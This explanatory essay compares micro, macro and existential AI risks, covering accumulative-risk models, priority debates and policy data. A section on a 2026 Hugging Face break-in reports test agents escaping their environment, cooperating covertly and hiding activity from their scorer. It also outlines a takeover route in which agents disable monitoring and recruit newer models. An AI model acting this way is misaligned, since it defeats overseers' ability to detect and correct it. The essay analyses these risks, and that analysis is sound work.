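Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fakes have become so common that people doubt genuine news, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. People riot, and distrust makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

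In the scenario, the attack is the trigger, but it is so destructive because of the years of damage before it. A less damaged world might have recovered from the same attack within weeks.

The last step, from collapse to existential catastrophe, is the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 showed. That connectedness is a good reason to expect a collapse to be worldwide, but it doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

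### The polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales's model consists of three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that each claim is plausible enough to investigate.

Suppose a cyberattack that closes one hospital would cause 20 deaths, and a false rumour that the city's other hospitals are full would cause 10. If both happen on the same day, patients who can't use the first hospital don't try the others, and 100 people die. The interaction accounts for 70 of those deaths:

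100 − (20 + 10) = 70

Bales focuses mainly on harms that reduce a society's ability to solve problems in general. If AI increases unemployment and inequality, the resulting unrest can weaken the state. Rich people in gated communities with private hospitals may not notice the damage or have much reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

From there, Bales describes three paths to existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. Competition could lead institutions to hand over most decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests or pursue poor measures of success, such as economic output regardless of pollution. AI systems could also seize power. This would be easier in a society that had already given them much of it and could no longer organise a response.

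Bales's paths explain permanence better than Kasirzadeh's scenario does, because the people or systems in control could block recovery. But Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. A serious AI accident might also lead to stricter regulation that prevents other harms, and the model includes no estimate of which effect would be stronger.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any crisis. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another reason is that these systems have always needed people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and pass on ideas.

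AI could make governments depend less on their citizens, which would weaken citizens' influence over them. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers. A general strike would soon leave it short of money, so it has to take workers' demands seriously. If AI companies later provide 95% of its revenue, the same strike would hardly affect its budget. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond less to them.

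Nobody has to intend this outcome. In the Production Web story, companies that keep human managers lose business, and a country that refuses military AI may similarly fall behind its rivals. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. Government payments funded by AI profits would let unemployed people keep buying food, but would leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

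In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs. Either would be existential if it permanently destroyed humanity's ability to choose its future.

Kasirzadeh, Bales and Kulveit and colleagues all describe slow routes to catastrophe, but their arguments differ in what builds up and how it ends.

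| | Kasirzadeh | Bales | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Damage that makes society fragile | Harms that worsen one another and reduce the ability to respond | Loss of human influence |
| Trigger event | Yes | Possible but not necessary | Not necessary |
| Warning signs | Visible crises | Visible crises | Possibly few, since the economy may be growing |
| Final outcome | Irreversible collapse | Lasting concentration of power, loss of control or AI takeover | Permanent disempowerment, possibly extinction |

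A stronger power grid and better emergency planning might prevent the collapse Kasirzadeh describes, but they would do little about gradual disempowerment, which could happen without any grid failure.

### Injustice and misinformation as risk factors

Critch and Russell argue in *TASRA* that racism, misinformation, election interference and other injustices are risk factors affecting humanity's ability to function and survive. A risk factor makes a bad outcome more likely without necessarily causing it, just as high blood pressure makes a stroke more likely. On this view, a false story about a vaccine can be a micro-level harm to the person who believes it and also slightly increase the risk of extinction.

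Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity will face a dangerous AI system that only international cooperation can stop, and a 10% chance that the cooperation will fail. If misinformation doubles the chance of failure, the overall risk doubles too:

1% × 10% = 0.1%

1% × 20% = 0.2%

Critch and Russell don't estimate the size of the effect. Bales's account of weakened societies explains how it might happen, but the real increase could be far smaller than in this example. Calling misinformation a risk factor for extinction is a much weaker claim than saying it could cause extinction by itself.

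### Can small harms become unrecoverable?

Ord's definition of existential catastrophe seems to rule out the accumulative view. As Kasirzadeh notes, Ord understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Ord could call the attack on the power grids in Kasirzadeh's scenario the decisive event, even though it was so destructive only because of what happened in the previous 15 years. Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into Ord's definition, because the point after which people can't regain control, if there is one, could pass without anybody noticing. Bostrom allowed for something similar in 2002, when he described a slow "whimper" that erodes humanity's potential or values and noted that early choices might make it inevitable. Whatever the event is called, the slow build-up matters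 because people could still intervene before the final step.

A more serious objection is that societies adapt. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes problems worse but leave out feedback that limits them. When people notice that a technology is hurting them, they organise, strike, change laws and sometimes riot. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Countries also regulate AI differently, so if people lose influence in one country, they might not lose it everywhere.

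Jedlička adds that people may react to advanced AI before it arrives. If enough voters expect it to take their jobs, they could elect a government that restricts it, which would help prevent the job losses they expected.

The history of lead supports this objection. Small doses added up to serious harm, but scientists found the cause and governments restricted lead. There is no precedent for many small harms adding up to a permanent loss for all of humanity.

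Resistance can also fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they have done so before. The writers' strike put pressure on studios because they needed writers. If AI could replace writers completely, a strike would put much less pressure on them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this loss of leverage, and also suggest that AI surveillance could let governments stop protests before they grow.

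The objection is therefore stronger against the early stages than the later ones. People today still have votes, jobs and the ability to strike, and Jedlička is right that slow scenarios should include how people use these powers. The accumulative view also depends on the claim that people will lose them before using them effectively. Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible argument for this claim, but nobody has shown that it will happen.

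### What evidence would count

No one can observe in advance that harm will be permanent, so the useful evidence is whether harms are accumulating faster than societies repair them. To test Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, researchers could compare recovery times after similar shocks. If power cuts of the same size took two days to fix in 2027, four in 2029 and eight in 2031, the system would probably be getting weaker. If recovery times stayed the same or fell, that would count against the hypothesis.

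Researchers could test Bales's claim about interaction by comparing cities that suffered a cyberattack, a disinformation campaign, both or neither. If the claim is right, the damage in cities that suffered both would be greater than the sum of the two separate effects.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for example through the share of major company decisions that AI systems make and the effectiveness of democratic processes. They also suggest tracking workers' share of national income, which in the United States has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If that share fell to 30% and governments also became less responsive to voters, their argument would look much stronger. If the share fell but governments remained just as responsive, the economic part of the argument would be right but the political part would be doubtful.

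Attempts to reverse automation would be especially informative. A tax office that has automated its work could run without AI for a week to see whether its staff can still do the job. If they couldn't, and the same was true of most offices in most countries, the loss of control would be harder to undo.

### Hacking at every level

AI-enabled hacking can cause harm at all three levels.

| What happens | Level | How people could recover |
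|---|---|---|
| A fake email that AI wrote tricks a man into giving away his bank password, and he loses $5,000 | Micro | The bank refunds him or he rebuilds his savings |
| Criminals use AI to attack hospitals and power stations, and a country loses electricity for a week | Macro | Engineers restart the grid and hospitals restore their records |
| AI systems take over the computers that run AI companies, governments and armies, and people never regain control | Existential | They can't |

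Many stolen passwords can add up to a national problem, and one of them might let an attacker into a power company, where a single fault spreads through the grid and causes a blackout. Repeated attacks can also exhaust the company's engineers. The blackout then harms people who were never hacked, such as a patient whose breathing machine stops. To illustrate the costs, Bales cites the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million and didn't involve modern AI.

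A larger attack alone would not turn a blackout into an existential catastrophe. Engineers can normally repair a grid because they control the tools they need. If AI systems controlled those tools and the monitoring that would reveal the problem, people might be unable to organise a repair.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Bales's February 2025 description of language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary is now out of date.

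The known harm from the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was fairly limited. It was micro-level because it fell on particular companies and perhaps some of their customers. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the agents reached five customer datasets and some internal credentials, and that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software changes that had reached users. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found no effect on OpenAI's own customer data or products.

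The risk the incident revealed is much larger. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the incident independently, describes hundreds of agents cooperating when they were supposed to work separately, and trying to hide what they were doing from the system that scored them. Compared with known cases of AI cheating six months earlier, the incident felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a judgement about how far AI behaviour has moved towards a takeover, not the probability of one.

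Cotra's route to a takeover has roughly five steps. Agents secretly keep themselves running inside an AI company, disable the monitoring that could expose them, and bring newer models into the scheme. The company then hands over more of its work to them, and governments and armies come to depend on the same systems. If each step had a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 59% chance. At 50% per step, it would have a 3% chance:

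0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

The incident is direct evidence only about the early steps. According to OpenAI, the agents were focused on the narrow goal of doing well on a test, and the company had reduced their usual refusals to help with hacking. There is no sign that they had a goal of controlling OpenAI or anything else. But the intrusion at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. That delay is worrying because a takeover of the kind Cotra describes would begin inside an AI company. Cotra also warns that future agents may hide their activity better, so the next serious incident might not give such a clear warning.

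In CSET's terms, the break-in was a harm event for Hugging Face, because the company suffered actual damage. For humanity, it was closer to a harm issue, like a self-driving car that runs a red light at an empty junction. Humans did not lose control of the world, but the same kind of failure could be far more dangerous when AI systems are more capable and people depend on them more.

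## Which level should come first

The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage, while the Dutch tax authority's fraud detection system pushed many families into debt. Someone who ranks AI risks by the harm they have already done would worry more about the Dutch system, but someone who ranks them by how bad they could become would worry more about the agents in the Hugging Face case.

### Three positions

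Some people would put present harms first, because these harms are certain, fall mostly on people with little power, and can often be fixed now. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment, quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) also argues for this view.

Part of the argument is about justice. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this worry "deferred justice", in which people AI has already wronged must wait until researchers have dealt with speculative dangers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a complaint from poorer countries that wealthy people in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant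 of actual suffering", and notes that Kenya had misinformation wars even before large language models.

Others would put existential risk first, because the loss would be permanent and would include everyone who might have lived later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a strong version of this view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, pays for a fund that typically gives $30 million to $40 million a year, mostly to reduce existential risk from AI. The title of *Big bang, low bar* refers to the principle that people should take worse outcomes seriously at lower probabilities.

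A third group sees little need to choose. In a University of Zurich news release, the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Roytburg and Miller argue that a truly safe system must also be just. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by someone who takes existential risk seriously, agrees that one concern need not displace the other. Kasirzadeh's accumulative view also reconciles the two concerns by treating present harms as possible steps towards an existential one. The two risks that most concerned the Delphi experts (weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power) don't fit neatly into either camp.

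### The argument in 2023

The dispute became prominent in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied that the letter focused on imaginary dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Gebru had lost her job at Google in 2020 after a disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models.

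In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began warning that AI might take over. When a CNN interviewer asked about Gebru and other earlier critics, Hinton said their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee, objected that present harms can be existential for the people who suffer them.

They were partly using one word in two senses, because a harm that is terminal for one person on Bostrom's grid does not necessarily threaten humanity. That distinction does not settle what to do first.

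Later that month Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not rank extinction above AI's other harms.

### The expected-value argument

The main argument for putting existential risk first multiplies the size of a loss by the chance of preventing it. Bostrom applied it in 2013 to his estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. Suppose a charity can either save a million lives for certain or pay for research that lowers the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one in 100 million:

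10¹⁶ × 1/100,000,000 = 100,000,000 expected lives

By this calculation, the research is 100 times better.

**Tiny probabilities.** The research will almost certainly make no difference, in which case the charity has let a million people die for nothing. The same reasoning seems to justify absurd choices. If a stranger promises to create 10³⁰ happy lives in exchange for your wallet, and you give the promise a one in 10²⁰ chance of being true, the expected benefit is 10 billion lives. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". One response is to ignore chances below some threshold, but any threshold is arbitrary.

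Many people who worry about AI reply that the danger is not tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. But the argument depends on the chance that a particular action will prevent the disaster, not on the chance of the disaster itself. The 5% is also an opinion. One of the two main arguments for existential risk from AI is that AI systems will tend to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes recent versions of this argument and says the level of political concern calls for a correspondingly strong argument.

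**Future people.** The result also depends heavily on how much future lives count. Bostrom's figure works out at 10 million new lives a year. If each year's lives count 1% less than those of the year before, the whole future is worth only as much as a billion lives today:

10,000,000 / 0.01 = 1,000,000,000

Even someone who counts all lives equally should allow for the chance that humanity will die out later anyway. If that chance stays at 1% per century, humanity can expect about 100 more centuries, or 10¹¹ lives. The table shows the expected number of lives the charity would save under each assumption, first with Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk and then with a reduction 10,000 times as large.

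| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Risk falls by 1 in 100 million | Risk falls by 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future people equally | 10¹⁶ | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Future people, with a 1% risk of extinction every century | 10¹¹ | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Future people, counting 1% less each year | 10⁹ | 10 | 100,000 |
| Only people alive today | 8 × 10⁹ | 80 | 800,000 |

With the tiny reduction, the research has a higher expected value than saving a million lives for certain only under the first assumption. With the larger reduction, its expected value is higher under the first two assumptions and slightly lower under the last.

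Defenders of the argument reasonably object that the 1% discount makes one death today matter more than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Their reply to the persistent risk is more speculative. Ord thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and could become much safer afterwards. If so, surviving this century is worth far more than the second row suggests, but nobody knows whether the danger will fall.

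It is also hard to know whether an action will lower the risk. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that people working on extreme risks get little useful feedback, because some of the dangers may appear only in the future. They also describe how Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, the main donor to Yudkowsky's research institute. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which was the first company whose stated aim was to build AI with general human-level abilities. It is still unclear whether the introduction made the world safer, by bringing people who cared about safety into the industry, or more dangerous, by speeding the industry up.

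Suppose the charity's research has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in 100 million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. On Bostrom's assumptions, it saves two million expected lives:

(51% − 49%) × 100,000,000 = 2,000,000

If the two chances are reversed, the result is a loss of two million. No one can estimate such chances to within two percentage points, so the charity can't use the calculation to decide what to do.

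The expected-value argument is most convincing for actions that could noticeably reduce a substantial risk, such as fixing a known weakness in how an AI company monitors its own systems. Such actions can be worthwhile even to someone who cares only about people alive today. The argument is weakest for actions with a tiny chance of success and a huge number of imagined beneficiaries. It also applies to the next dollar rather than a whole budget, so once donors have paid for the best safety projects, another $1 million may do more good helping people challenge unfair decisions.

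Knowing that a harm is already happening does not guarantee that it can be remedied. A new law might fail to stop voice-cloning fraud because the criminals live abroad. But officials can count victims before and after the law and change it if it does not work, which is an advantage over trying to reduce existential risk.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

A common objection to warnings about extinction is that they distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data.

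| Experiment | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US |

One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

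People who read headlines about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate risks | Earlier experiment | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in experiment 1 | +0.12, not significant |
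| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in experiment 2, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 in experiment 2, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Significant" here allows for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% level, about three would look significant even if the headlines had no effect:

69 × 5% ≈ 3.5

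The fall of 0.42 is the only real sign of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi call the effects on immediate harms mixed, which is more cautious than their title. Still, the results are good evidence against a large distraction effect, at least right after people read a few headlines. Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

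Warnings about extinction may be less persuasive than their critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern about AI rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### What the news covers

Extinction also takes up a small share of AI news. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract 47,731 descriptions of negative impacts from 16,312 articles and sort them by type. About 31% of the descriptions were of societal risks and 3% were of existential risks. The shares were higher when counted by article, at 51% and 7% respectively, because one article can describe several harms.

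GPT-4o's labels were imperfect, and its published instructions contained the wrong definition of existential threats, apparently copied from the category for ethical risks. But two of the researchers had labelled 1,060 of the descriptions by hand, and they classed 28% as societal and 4% as existential, similar to GPT-4o's shares.

The "societal" category differs from the macro level because it includes fraud and defamation, which often harm particular people. Privacy and discrimination are in a separate category, which makes up 19% of the total. The sample also leaves out most paywalled articles and all articles in other languages. Even a perfect count could not show how much journalists would have written about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction.

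### Laws, budgets and research

Public concern and news coverage don't determine how institutions spend their time and money. A person can be very worried about both bias and extinction, but a regulator with ten inspectors can't assign all ten to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

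*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposals and executive orders. The study used a language model to record which risks each document mentioned and whether it described detailed measures against them.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
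|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

AI pursuing its own goals appears in about 6% of the documents, less than half as many as mention discrimination, which suggests that existential risk isn't crowding out everything else. Inequality and the environment get just as little attention, so the neglected risks include some from every level. The counts leave out general laws, such as those against discrimination in hiring, and many of the documents are proposals that never took effect.

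*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes loss of control as a mainstream political priority, citing international summits and the new AI safety institutes. Both accounts can be right, because a government can set up a specialist institute and still not mention loss of control in most of its policies.

The states show a similar pattern. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July. Fourteen deal with companion chatbots and at least six restrict health insurers' use of AI, while only Illinois had passed a new bill on frontier model safety. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, most visibly in Colorado, which cut back its 2024 law. Babwah Brennen suggests that the Trump administration's pressure on state AI laws influenced which subjects legislators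 chose, and does not link the collapse to fear of extinction.

The AI safety and AI ethics research communities are about the same size but mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller found 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics and 609 about both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were within one community. The safety papers include work on ordinary reliability and security, so only some of them are about existential risk.

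Charitable funding is growing on both sides. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), whose figures are often best guesses, reports that the largest donor to AI safety is more than doubling its grants this year. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* announced a five-year programme by ten foundations on issues such as work, democracy and education. The programme averages $100 million a year, less than Longview directed in the six months to June 2026.

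There is little sign that recent talk of extinction diverted safety money from present harms, although the money could have gone to them. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders have been in the field for a long time, and the bulletin finds few large new donors. A better test would be whether foundations that used to fund work on bias cut that funding when they began to fund AI safety.

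### Where the levels compete

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on security risks and not on bias or freedom of speech (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned". Kyle told Parliament that the institute's priorities had not changed and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere.

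The institute's list of security risks includes fraud and child sexual abuse as well as chemical and biological weapons, so the change did not simply put catastrophic harms ahead of present ones. Some micro-level harms gained priority and others, including bias, lost it. Whether victims of bias are worse off depends on what the rest of the government does for them.

The conflict is sharper when one measure reduces risk at one level and increases it at another. For example, if a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model. A hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere, and a university can test it for bias. Small firms and poorer countries also depend less on a few large companies, which reduces the concentration of power.

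But criminals can download the same weights and remove the safeguards. If a company finds that a model on its own servers can help someone make a biological weapon, it can withdraw the model within hours, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The benefits are also limited. Publishing the weights of the largest models doesn't give everyone equal power, because those models need expensive computers.

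The best decision depends on the model. If its dangerous abilities are no greater than those of models people can already download, keeping it closed achieves little. If it is the first that could guide a novice through making a weapon, the company has a strong reason to wait, even if waiting somewhat reduces competition. The company could also give outside researchers supervised access, which would help with testing but do little to spread power.

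Monitoring users creates a similar conflict. A company that scans every conversation might catch someone planning a biological attack, but it would also read what other people say about their health and marriages. A government could use the same system to find its critics.

### Where one measure helps at several levels

Incident reporting can help at every level because the same fault can cause both small and large harms. Suppose 300 customers report that an AI shopping agent bought the wrong goods and hid the mistake, and each lost $50. A regulator could make the company repay the total, which is only $15,000. Other firms that use the same model to manage stock or payments could learn about the fault from the reports, and safety researchers could learn that the model conceals its failures. That concealment would matter far more in a system that helps run a power grid. To get all these benefits,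 the regulator has to record what the AI did as well as how much money people lost.

Outside testing is useful for similar reasons, since companies have an incentive to overlook faults in their own products. Illinois has become the third state with a frontier-model law, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and its law requires yearly third-party audits. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists California bills that would require independent audits of companion chatbots to protect children. An auditor who looks for sexual content in conversations with a 12-year-old needs different skills from one who tests whether a model will help with nerve gas, but both need access to the model, protection from retaliation and independence from the company that pays them.

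Even these measures can create problems at another level. Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, worries that rules designed for the largest developers will also burden small firms that build on their models. If only a few big companies could afford the audits, a law against catastrophic risk would increase the concentration of power. Legislators can reduce this problem by limiting the duties to the largest developers, as California does with its revenue threshold for safety frameworks.

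Shared measures ease the choice between levels but don't remove it. Preventing unfair loan refusals takes different work from protecting against biological weapons or stopping an AI takeover. A regulator with ten inspectors might assign four to reporting and testing that help at every level, but it would still have to decide which levels the other six should work on.
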